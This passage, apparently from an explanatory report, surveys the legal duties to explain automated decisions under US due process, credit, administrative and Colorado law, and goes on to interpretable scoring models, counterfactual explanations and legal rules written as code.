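The agency might also say that its ground was the score itself, and that no official considered missed payments. The court would then have to decide whether relying on the score was reasonable, which requires evidence about the system as a whole. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes adding a "Model and System Dossier" to the administrative record, covering the purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions of each AI system that an agency uses in a decision. Federal agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, so courts would have many occasions to use one. The dossier would help establish which model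 ran and how well it worked, but to review a particular refusal, a court would also need that applicant's data and the grounds for the refusal.

The rule governs when an agency gives its reasons but does little to test whether they are true. Judges normally presume that officials' stated reasons are their real ones, and inquire further only on a strong showing of bad faith. They occasionally reject a stated reason, as the Supreme Court did in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), when the record showed that officials had contrived their reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. An agency whose software prints a plausible sentence beside every refusal would satisfy the timing rule even if the sentence had nothing to do with the score. With software, though, a court can order a test to find out whether the two were related.

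### Due process: Houston, Idaho and Arkansas

Under the Constitution, government may not take away a person's liberty or property without due process of law. This rule does not apply to private companies such as banks. Property here includes a job with legal protection against dismissal, and benefits that a person already receives. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must get a notice detailing the reasons, and a hearing, before their payments stop. To decide how much process other cases require, courts apply *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) and weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and how far more safeguards would reduce it, and the burden on the government.

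The Houston school district rated teachers with EVAAS, software from the company SAS that compares pupils' test results with the results it predicted for them. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS withheld its equations and source code from the teachers as trade secrets, and the district did not have them either. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial. A typing error or a fault in the code could have led to a teacher losing their job, and teachers had no meaningful way to find out. The district had also told teachers that it could not correct one person's score without rerunning the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' scores.

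Smith did not order SAS to reveal its formula. He wrote that if an agency bases such decisions on secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy while leaving the algorithms secret. He also rejected a separate claim that using the scores was irrational, so he objected because teachers could not check the scores, not because of their quality. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

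An Idaho state department used a formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. In 2011 many of the budgets fell. The department did not explain the cuts in its notices and called the formula a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the federal judge Lynn Winmill barred the department from making cuts without adequate notice, and an appeals court upheld that order in 2015.

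The lawsuit also forced the department to disclose the formula. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, whose Idaho branch brought the case, the state had thrown out about two thirds of the records it gathered to build the formula, because of data-entry errors and nonsensical figures. In 2016 Winmill ruled that the formula itself violated due process because it gave arbitrary results for many people. He ordered the department to improve it, test it regularly and explain its results better. Even a clear and accurate notice would not have been enough, because the calculation it explained was flawed.

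Nurses in Arkansas had used their judgment to decide how many hours of home care people on Medicaid should get. In 2016 the state switched to an algorithm, and some people with severe disabilities lost many hours a week. Their notices gave the new number of hours without a proper reason for the change. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), a federal judge barred the state from reducing the claimants' hours until it sent them notices that explained why. In 2022 a federal appeals court let claims for damages over the notices proceed against some officials personally.

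In a second Arkansas case often cited alongside this one, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary ban on the algorithm because the department had probably failed to give the public proper notice of the new rule before adopting it. The decision was not based on due process. A trial judge struck the rule down in 2018.

Due process does not always entitle people to see a formula. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score calculated by a secret formula when sentencing, provided that they received written warnings about its limits and did not treat it as decisive. The defendant could check his answers to the questionnaire behind the score but not how the software weighed them, which was the same problem that troubled Smith in the Houston case. The best explanation for the different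 rulings is how much each decision depended on the score, but this holds only if judges really do treat the risk score as one factor among several.

### The main reasons for refusing credit

Lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender must normally tell an applicant the outcome within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons in writing or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. It must answer such a request within 30 days. The duty applies whether an employee or a model made the decision.

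The statement must be specific and give the principal reasons. Regulation B explicitly bars lenders from saying only that the applicant did not meet their internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Svea Ekonomi's reply to its Finnish customer, that it had relied on a credit rating, would not have met this requirement.

The official commentary on the regulation adds details that matter to a reviewer:

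- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- If the lender used a scoring system, it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- It must disclose the real reason even if the applicant will not see the connection with creditworthiness. The commentary's example is the age of a car.
- It does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.
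- More than four reasons are unlikely to help.

Working out which factors were the principal ones takes some arithmetic, which the next section covers.

Under this duty, as under the Court of Justice's ruling in CK's case, an explanation must be faithful, but it can contain much less. An American applicant learns that "length of employment" counted against them, but not how long would have been enough. However, an American lender usually has to give its reasons without waiting for a lawsuit, and those reasons can reveal an unlawful ground. A lender that used Svea Ekonomi's scoring rule in the United States would have had to list the applicant's sex whenever it was one of the main reasons, and the same Act forbids lenders to discriminate by sex.

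An applicant who does not get a proper statement can sue for actual damages, punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case, and an order requiring the lender to comply, but winning does not normally get them the loan.

### The Bureau's guidance on complex models

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, published two circulars on how these rules apply to modern models. The first, in May 2022, dealt with algorithms so complex that the lender cannot identify the reasons for a refusal. The Bureau said that the lender must still give specific reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. In practice, a lender cannot lawfully use a model to refuse people if it cannot explain the refusals.

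In a footnote, the Bureau said that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate the model, and that lenders must still be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The Bureau neither banned nor approved tools like SHAP.

The second circular, issued in September 2023, concerned the checklist of common reasons on the Bureau's sample forms. Lenders may not tick the nearest box if it does not describe the real reason. For example, if a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop and what they buy, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender should identify the particular behaviour.

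The status of the circulars themselves is less certain. In May 2025, under new leadership, the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents and announced that it would keep reviewing the rest. Anyone citing either circular in late 2026 would first need to check its status with the Bureau. But circulars were never binding, and withdrawing one does not change the Act or the regulation. Colorado's legislators still treated the federal notices as mandatory in 2026, and allowed lenders to use them to comply with the state's own law. Regulation B itself bans vague reasons and "you failed to reach the required score", and its commentary requires accuracy. If the circulars have been withdrawn, lenders and reviewers lose the Bureau's stated view that an after-the-fact approximation needs validating, though a court could easily reach the same view from the accuracy requirement.

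### Colorado's new law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), signed on 14 May, replaced it with a narrower law that applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the start. By 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan treated the January date as firm in *A view from DC* (2026).

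The law covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, though many insurers and health-care providers are exempt from most of it. It applies when software "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the software's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The law still applies if an official signs the decision, whereas a signature can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

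Before using such software, the deployer must give people clear notice, for which a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send them:

- a plain-language description of the decision and of the software's role in it
- instructions for finding out the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used
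- an explanation of their rights to correct wrong data and to ask for human review

This list does not include the reasons for the decision. Someone could learn that a scoring tool played a part and that it used employment data, and still not know why they lost the job. By contrast, the statute requires the reviewer to have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, though not the source code or model weights. The reviewer must also be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the relevant available evidence, and not simply default to the software's answer. But the deployer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

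The attorney general must adopt rules on both the disclosure and the review by 1 January 2027, and the first draft would fill the gap. *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), proposed on 11 August, would require the disclosure to describe the principal reasons accurately. If a reason rested on a score, the deployer would have to reveal the score and the personal data behind it. If it rested on an inference, such as a guess at someone's social class from their address and work history, the deployer would have to identify the inference and the data. A deployer that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons would be in breach, which is the position the Bureau took in 2022.

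The August draft also bars automated tools from assisting in human review and requires the reviewer's own reasons to address the evidence in the case instead of repeating the software's general logic. But one of its examples is hard to reconcile with the statute. A shop refuses someone a store card, and the reviewer confirms that the software worked as intended and that the applicant's credit score was too low. The draft would let the reviewer stop there, even though the statute's definition of review includes looking at the underlying evidence.

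These details may change in the final rules, which are due by the end of the year. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* scheduled a revised draft for September and a hearing for 26 October, but the draft appeared on 6 October.

Businesses mostly object to the timetable and scope of the draft rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues that the rules go beyond the statute in places and should not apply until at least twelve months after publication. The attorney general's office has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that this promise is not binding and leaves the key terms undefined. Technology and banking groups also complained at the hearing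 that the rules might conflict with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined two consumer groups in asking for stronger rules. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student whose comment is summarised in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, wants reasons specific enough to investigate. An applicant who hears only that "employment information" counted against them has nothing to check, but if they learn that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, they can dispute the record or how the employer applied its requirement. Thornhill also wants institutions to give their reasons for acting on a score, separately from the factors that produced it. This is a sound criticism of the August draft, which accepts "credit score and length of employment" as a specific enough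 reason.

People in Colorado will not be able to sue under this law for a missing explanation, whatever the final rules require. Only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually first give the organisation 60 days to correct any violation that can be corrected, unless the organisation acted knowingly or repeatedly. People can still bring claims under other laws, such as those against discrimination.

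California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they cover fewer systems, because they apply only to software that substantially replaces human decision-making. But they let people ask how the software processed their information to produce its output, which is closer to the European right than anything in Colorado's statute.

### Who can demand what

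| Who can demand it | What they can demand | When | What a court does if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone challenging a federal agency's decision | The agency's own grounds, clear enough to review | At the time of the decision; afterwards the agency may elaborate but not add reasons | Asks for a fuller account, or sets the decision aside and sends it back; the agency may then refuse again for better reasons |
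| Someone losing a protected public job or a benefit | Notice of the reasons and a real chance to check and contest them | Usually before the loss takes effect | Blocks the cut or the policy until the government puts it right; may order better notices or testing |
| Someone refused credit | Specific, accurate principal reasons | With the refusal, normally within 30 days of a complete application, or within 30 days of asking | Awards damages and orders the lender to comply; does not normally award the loan |
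| Someone in Colorado after an adverse decision | A description of the decision and the software's role, and how to get details, correct data and ask for review; principal reasons too if the final rules keep them | Within 30 days, for decisions from 1 January 2027 | Nothing unless the attorney general sues; can then impose penalties |
| A human reviewer in Colorado | The software's intended use, limitations, types of input and principal factors | When reviewing the decision | As in the row above |

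## Scoring models simple enough to be their own explanation

Lenders can meet many of the legal duties described so far by showing how a model calculated the score, provided the calculation is short. The most familiar model of this kind is the scorecard, which divides each feature into bands, gives each band a fixed number of points and adds up the applicant's points. In the invented scorecard below, an applicant for a small loan needs 50 points to pass.

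| Feature | Bands and points | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the last two years | none 30, one 18, two or more 5 | two: 5 points |
| Debt repayments as a share of income | under 10% 25, 10–35% 15, over 35% 5 | 20%: 15 points |
| Time in current job | under two years 6, two to five years 12, longer 19 | three years: 12 points |
| Time at current address | under one year 4, one to five years 10, longer 13 | two years: 10 points |
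| Total | | 42 points |

The applicant is eight points short, so the lender refuses the loan. The calculation contains only the four entries, so listing them describes it exactly. Each entry also depends on a single feature, so two missed payments earn 5 points whatever else is in the applicant's file. In SHAP figures for a neural network, two missed payments can count more for one applicant than for another.

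A scorecard shows exactly how the points add up, but not why a second missed payment deducts 13 points or whether the lender recorded the payments correctly. If one of the entries is a credit score from an outside agency, the scorecard doesn't show how the agency calculated it.

### Rule lists and additive models

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that software checks in order, stopping at the first one that fits. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives one that predicts whether the police will arrest a person within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everyone else. For a 22-year-old with two prior offences, the whole explanation is that the second rule fits and the first does not.

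A program called CORELS found this list in under a minute, using records from Broward County, Florida. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

Scorecards belong to a larger family called additive models, in which

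score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here b is a starting value, x₁ to xₚ are the applicant's features, and each f turns one feature into a contribution to the score. Each f is a step function in a scorecard and a straight line in a linear model. Newer methods such as the explainable boosting machine (EBM) fit a free-form curve to each feature. The lender can print each curve as a chart, and anyone can read an applicant's contributions off the charts and add them up.

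Many of these models then convert the score into a probability, which makes an explanation harder to word. In another of Rudin's examples, a five-item points list for predicting arrest after release, a score of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50%, 2 means 73.1%, 3 means 88.1% and 4 means 95.3%. The formula for the risk is 1/(1 + e^(1 − score)). Going from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points of risk, while going from 3 to 4 adds only seven. An explanation should report the points each answer added to the score, because a statement like "Your age added 23 percentage points to your risk" would be true only of people with certain other answers.

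### Working out the principal reasons

Regulation B requires an American lender to give its principal reasons for a refusal, but the scorecard alone does not determine which reasons are the principal ones. The applicant earned the fewest points for missed payments, but the features have different ranges, so their points cannot be compared directly. Nobody can earn more than 13 points for time at an address, so 10 is a good score for that feature but would be a poor one for missed payments.

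The lender needs something to compare the applicant's points with. The official commentary on the regulation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two methods for identifying the features on which those points fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants whose total was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score", and the other uses the average for all applicants.

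| Feature | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 5 | 18 | 13 | 24 | 19 |
| Debt | 15 | 17 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Time in job | 12 | 10 | −2 | 17 | 5 |
| Time at address | 10 | 7 | −3 | 9 | −1 |

Missed payments are the first reason whether the lender compares the applicant with people who only just passed or with all applicants. The second reason is debt in the first comparison and time in job in the second. In this example, people who only just pass have usually been in their jobs for less time than applicants in general, so the applicant's three years looks good compared with those who only just passed but poor compared with all applicants.

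The commentary lets the lender use either of these two methods, or another whose results are substantially similar to those of either. Two lenders with identical scorecards could therefore send this applicant different but accurate letters. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that it is unclear whether lenders use these methods. To check a letter, a reviewer needs to know the scorecard, the method and the averages.

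Listing four reasons, the most that the commentary thinks helpful, would be a mistake here because the fourth would be time at address, on which the applicant did better than both averages.

The commentary also covers the other steps that many lenders combine with a scorecard. If a rule automatically refuses applicants, for example because of a bankruptcy, the lender must name that factor. If an applicant passes the scorecard and an employee then turns them down, the reasons must come from what the employee considered.

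### Counterfactual statements

Principal reasons do not tell the applicant how much would have been enough. Counterfactual statements do. One missed payment fewer would have earned 18 points instead of 5:

18 + 15 + 12 + 10 = 55

Debt repayments in the lowest band would have earned 25 points instead of 15:

5 + 25 + 12 + 10 = 52

Either change would have got the applicant the loan. More time in the job would not, since even the top band would bring the total only to 49. So time in job can be a principal reason even though no change to it alone would have helped. A letter based on the average of all applicants would also leave out debt, although lowering it would have been enough.

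In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explaining automated decisions by stating what would have had to be different for the result to change. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 who would have got it with £45,000. The statement assumes that every other variable stays constant, and ideally it describes the smallest change that would alter the decision. They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better result next time.

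This approach is attractive because nobody has to understand the model. Software can find a suitable change by running the model repeatedly with altered inputs, and a reviewer with access to the model can check the answer the same way. The approach works as well for a neural network as for a scorecard.

Barocas and colleagues object that "as little as possible" hides several choices. On the scorecard above, both changes move the applicant up one band, but the change in debt is smaller in points, at 10 against 13. Software usually scales each feature by how much it varies in the lender's data, so one lender might treat $5,000 of income as equivalent to a year in a job, while another might use $10,000. Neither figure reflects how hard it would be for this applicant to make the change.

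Features also do not correspond neatly to things people can do. Nobody can undo a missed payment, so the applicant can only wait until it is more than two years old. Suppose they learn that lower debt would have been enough, take a better-paid job and pay off what they owe. Their points for debt rise to 25, but their points for time in job fall to 6:

5 + 25 + 6 + 10 = 46

The lender refuses the applicant again. The statement about debt was true as long as nothing else changed, but it didn't tell them that time in job also counted.

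Counterfactual advice also assumes that the model won't change, but the lender may have retrained it by the time the applicant comes back. This is why Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual statement as a promise. Increasing a feature may also raise the score only up to a point. For example, people with two to four years in a job may score higher than those with five or more. Even someone who follows the lender's advice and qualifies may be offered only an interest rate they would never accept.

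Barocas and colleagues also worry about the lender's power to choose which changes to mention, the weakness that Svea Ekonomi's case illustrated earlier. A tool that looks for the easiest changes might leave out race only because race is hard to change. Giving people more counterfactual statements would help, but enough of them would reveal the model, and many companies like the technique because it keeps the model secret. Wachter and colleagues had suggested offering several varied statements, not just the closest one.

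The available tools are too narrow for that suggestion. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, a 2026 analysis, separates necessary reasons from sufficient ones and finds that nearly all existing methods produce a single type of sufficient reason. For our applicant, fewer missed payments or lower debt would each have been sufficient, but neither was necessary, because the top bands for job and address together would also have brought the total to 52.

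A reviewer who has the scorecard does not depend on what the lender chooses to show. Its four features have three bands each, which gives 81 combinations, and a spreadsheet can list them all, including the 49 that pass. Nobody could read such a list for a model with hundreds of features.

### Rudin's case against black boxes

Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that organisations should use models people can understand for high-stakes decisions, rather than use black-box models and then try to explain them. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated for anyone to follow.

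One argument for simple scoring models is that after-the-fact explanations of more complex models may not be faithful. An explanation that matched the model perfectly could be used in its place. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about the model in a tenth of cases, and the reader doesn't know which ones.

Even an explanation that predicts a model's output well may rely on different features from the model. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a simple model that uses race can approximate the scores of a tool that does not.

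Complicated models also make unnoticed mistakes more likely. COMPAS uses more than 130 items of information. If clerks get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). The three-rule list above used little more than age and prior offences, and was about as accurate on the Florida data. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this, whereas they could see at once which factors the rule list leaves out.

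An explanation that fails for the whole model can still be right about the case under review, so the argument about faithfulness is weaker than it seems. A reviewer can test a statement like "You would have passed with one fewer missed payment" by running the model. The stronger objection is that a true explanation can leave out most of what affected the decision, and a reviewer without a readable model can't easily tell when it has.

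Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable models on the same task. Both proposals would cost money because a good simple model often takes more expert time to build. Companies that charge for each prediction would also have little left to sell.

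### How much accuracy a simple model loses

The usual objection to simple models is that they make more mistakes. This matters to applicants as well as lenders, because some of those mistakes mean refusing people who would have repaid.

Rudin calls it a myth that simple models must be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful features such as income and payment history. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data, and the team gained far more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black-box model to predict default and then explain it. Interpretable models did just as well as the black boxes, and an additive model from Rudin's group won a prize. Rudin theorizes that limited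 data usually allow many models of nearly equal accuracy, and that a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one.

In a broader test, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. Across 68,500 runs, it found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

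More recent results are less favourable. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a public leaderboard for predictions from tables of data, and Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce its state at the end of October 2026. These are four of the 99 entries, scored on 38 classification datasets:

| Model | Type | Elo rating | Average room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | Foundation model for tables | 1,929 | 4.1% |
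| LightGBM | Many decision trees added together | 1,416 | 19.3% |
| EBM | Additive model | 1,302 | 22.1% |
| Linear model | Additive model with straight lines | 1,070 | 32.1% |

In *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), the difference between two models' Elo ratings gives the expected chance that one beats the other, and a standard random forest, another model made of decision trees, is fixed at 1,000. On the usual Elo scale, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about two datasets in three, and LimiX-2 should beat the EBM on about 97%.

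Elo counts a narrow win the same as a large one, so the last column matters more. It shows how much lower the best model's error was on each dataset, on average. For yes-or-no predictions, the error is one minus the AUC. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random bad payer as riskier than a random good one. If an EBM had an AUC of 0.80, an error 22% lower would mean an AUC of about 0.84. The gap between the EBM and LightGBM is much smaller, and with default settings the EBM was ahead, with an Elo of 1,245 against 1,185.

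The gap has only recently become large. LightGBM came third in the leaderboard's 2025 results but had dropped to 25th overall by October 2026, mostly because foundation models overtook it. Developers train these models in advance on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. A foundation model takes the lender's past cases as input each time it makes a prediction, so the lender has no formula fitted to those cases to print.

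The 38 datasets come from many fields, so they do not show how much a lender would lose. But Rudin's claim that there is often no significant difference is harder to defend now than in 2018. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says that additive models do worse where combinations of many features dominate but remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets. A lender also cannot just pick the best simple model from a ranking. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification.

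For these reasons, Rudin's weaker proposal is more useful. A lender can fit a good additive model to its own records and tell the reviewer how much accuracy it would lose by using that model instead of a black box. If the loss is tiny, the lender has little excuse for using the black box, but if it is large, someone has to decide how many more wrong refusals to accept in return for an exact explanation.

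### What an exact explanation can still hide

When features are correlated, the points assigned to each are partly arbitrary. For example, people who have been in their job a long time have often been at their address a long time too. If everyone fell in the same band for both, the lender could move six points from the top job band to the top address band without changing anyone's total. But this would change the average points for each feature, and therefore the principal reasons. So a scorecard is good evidence of what the lender did, but it doesn't reliably show what makes people fail to repay.

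A purely additive model can't represent interactions between features, so it has to treat a given level of debt as equally bad at every income. Developers can add a term for a pair of features, such as debt and income, but 20 features make 190 possible pairs. These terms also make the explanation harder to write. If high debt combined with low income lowers the score by eight points, a letter that gives only the debt as the reason is incomplete.

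Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the charts of pairs produced by methods such as EBM are often so irregular that practitioners cannot interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike's alternative allows each pair only a simple, smooth hill shape. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as additive models with unrestricted pairs. Its accuracy still depended on how many components a person was prepared to inspect.

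Features can also stand in for protected traits. A reader can at least see when a model uses such a trait openly. Rudin mentions a 1928 points list for predicting parole violations that counted being a "recent immigrant" against people. Time in job looks neutral, but people who have taken time off to raise children, most of them women, tend to have less of it. "Length of employment" would be a faithful reason for refusing them, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the feature is linked to sex.

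Additive models make it easy to measure how much each feature contributes to the gap between two groups' average scores, because that gap is the sum of the gaps in points from each feature. If men average five points more than women, and three of the five come from time in job, an auditor knows to question that feature. The auditor needs to know each applicant's sex to do this, and the lender may not have recorded it.

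The legal consequences of such a finding are now uncertain in the United States. Regulation B used to include an "effects test", which prohibited neutral practices that disproportionately harmed some groups (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test effective 21 July 2026 and now maintains that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act never covered such practices. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* objects that this contradicts 50 years of consistent authority, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the Bureau.

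## Legal rules written as code

For many public decisions, a statute already sets the rule, whereas lenders fit scoring models to past cases. A statute might, for example, grant a benefit to anyone whose income is below a certain figure, with stated exceptions. In a practice known as rules as code, a programmer writes the statute as rules that a computer applies to the facts of a person's case. The program can then return the outcome together with the chain of rules that led to it.

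In 1986, Sergot, Sadri, Kowalski and colleagues published a version of the British Nationality Act 1981 in Prolog, a programming language for stating rules and deriving what follows from them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists later government projects. New Zealand began a programme in 2018, New South Wales translated a gaming regulation into code in 2020, and the French public finance administration has coded parts of its tax law. Most of this work is still at the pilot stage and concentrates on benefits and tax.

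### A heating grant with an exception

Suppose a statute creates a heating grant in two sections:

- Section 1: A person is entitled to the grant if their monthly income is below 1,000 euros, unless section 2 excludes them.
- Section 2: This section excludes anyone who lives in a care home, unless they pay for their own heating.

s(CASP), a system that runs rules of this kind, accepts them in nearly the same form. P stands for any person and I for their income, ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and".

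```
entitled(P) :- income(P, I), I #< 1000, not excluded(P).
excluded(P) :- care_home(P), not pays_heating(P).
```

An official enters two facts about an applicant called Maria:

```
income(maria, 850).
care_home(maria).
```

The program works backwards from the question. To decide whether Maria is entitled to the grant, it finds the rule for entitlement and checks each condition. Her income is low enough. To find out whether section 2 excludes her, it checks the second rule. She lives in a care home and nothing on file shows that she pays for heating, so the program refuses the grant.

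Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, explain how s(CASP) turns these steps into text. For every rule it generates a mirror-image rule that states when the original fails, so it can explain refusals as well as awards. The programmer can attach an English sentence to each condition and include the section number. Tidied up a little, the printout would read:

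```
Maria is not entitled to the grant under section 1, because
    her income is 850 euros, which is below 1,000, and
    section 2 excludes her, because
        she lives in a care home, and
        there is no evidence that she pays for her own heating.
```

If Maria brings in her heating bills, the official adds one fact, `pays_heating(maria)`, and the result changes:

```
Maria is entitled to the grant under section 1, because
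    her income is 850 euros, which is below 1,000, and
    there is no evidence that section 2 excludes her, because
        she lives in a care home, and
        she pays for her own heating.
```

This kind of printout is called a proof tree. It is a built-in explanation and is faithful to the program because its lines are the steps the program took. Arias and colleagues tested s(CASP) on a program with nearly 80 pages of rules that recommends treatments for heart failure. Producing the explanation made the program at most 15% slower.

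A reviewer should look first at any line containing "there is no evidence that". The program treats a missing fact as false, so in the first printout it refuses Maria because a field is empty. s(CASP) also lets a programmer require positive evidence that she does not pay. The choice between these versions determines who has the burden of proof, and a programmer might make it without realizing that.

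A proof tree may also leave out some of the grounds for a refusal. In one of Arias and colleagues' examples, a patient has two separate reasons not to have laser eye surgery, but s(CASP) prints only one because one is enough to rule out the surgery. If Maria's income had been 1,200 euros, her printout could have mentioned the income and not the care home. An office that uses such a system should set it to report every ground.

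### Keeping the code next to the statute

Statutes often state a general rule and then change it several paragraphs later. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language designed around this drafting pattern. The paper's main example is section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which exempts part of a home seller's profit from income tax. One paragraph caps the exemption at $250,000, and a later one raises the cap to $500,000 for certain married couples.

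In Catala, a lawyer and a programmer copy each paragraph of the statute into the file and write its code directly underneath. The code for the higher cap starts with the word "exception", which gives it priority over the general cap. When the program needs the cap for a particular couple, it looks at the exceptions first:

- If exactly one exception applies, it uses that value.
- If none applies, it uses the general rule.
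- If two apply and neither has priority over the other, it stops with an error.

The error is useful because it means either the programmer has left out a priority or the law contradicts itself. A program that took the first matching rule would hide the problem.

A reviewer can compare the code with the paragraph above it and often see that somebody had to interpret the text. Section 121 requires the seller to have owned and lived in the home for two years out of five. Merigoux and colleagues wrote two years as 730 days, following a tax regulation, and let the periods of ownership and residence fall at different times.

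Different people may translate the same law into code differently. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites an experiment in which legally trained coders translated parts of the Australian Copyright Act and produced diverging versions unless they had first agreed on the key terms. Coders can also miss a rule. Merigoux and colleagues found a bug in what they call the official implementation of French family benefits. *Grading Executable Legal Rules* describes the bug as a rule missing from a program called OpenFisca. A proof tree from such a program would have accurately reflected code that was wrong about the law.

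### Which argument defeated which

In some disputes the two sides keep answering each other, and no fixed list of exceptions covers every argument they might make. Argumentation systems represent such a dispute as a graph, with arguments as points and attacks as arrows between them. An argument stands if every argument that attacks it falls, and it falls if any argument that attacks it stands.

*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) gives the example of a driver with a green light who hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian claims that the driver was at fault. The driver replies that the pedestrian crossed on red, but this argument fails because the pedestrian was a child who did not understand traffic rules, and nobody rebuts that. The driver also says the child ran out unpredictably. The pedestrian's side answers that there was time to stop, and the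 driver replies that he reacted as well as he could. This last argument and the claim that he was distracted attack each other.

The graph shows that the case depends on whether the driver was distracted. If he was, the claim against him succeeds. If he reacted as well as he could, that claim fails, but so does his own claim that the pedestrian was at fault, because nobody has answered the argument that he was speeding. Prajescu and Confalonieri award the case to the pedestrian because that side has the larger set of arguments. This does not follow from the attacks, which leave both outcomes open until somebody decides whether the driver was distracted.

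This form of explanation suits a tribunal because it shows which argument the tribunal would have to reject to reverse the outcome. Some versions also assign each argument a value, such as customer protection or fairness, and an attack fails if the court ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. But someone has to supply the arguments, the attacks and the ranking, and the graph does not show the reasons for those choices.

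### Asking for the missing facts

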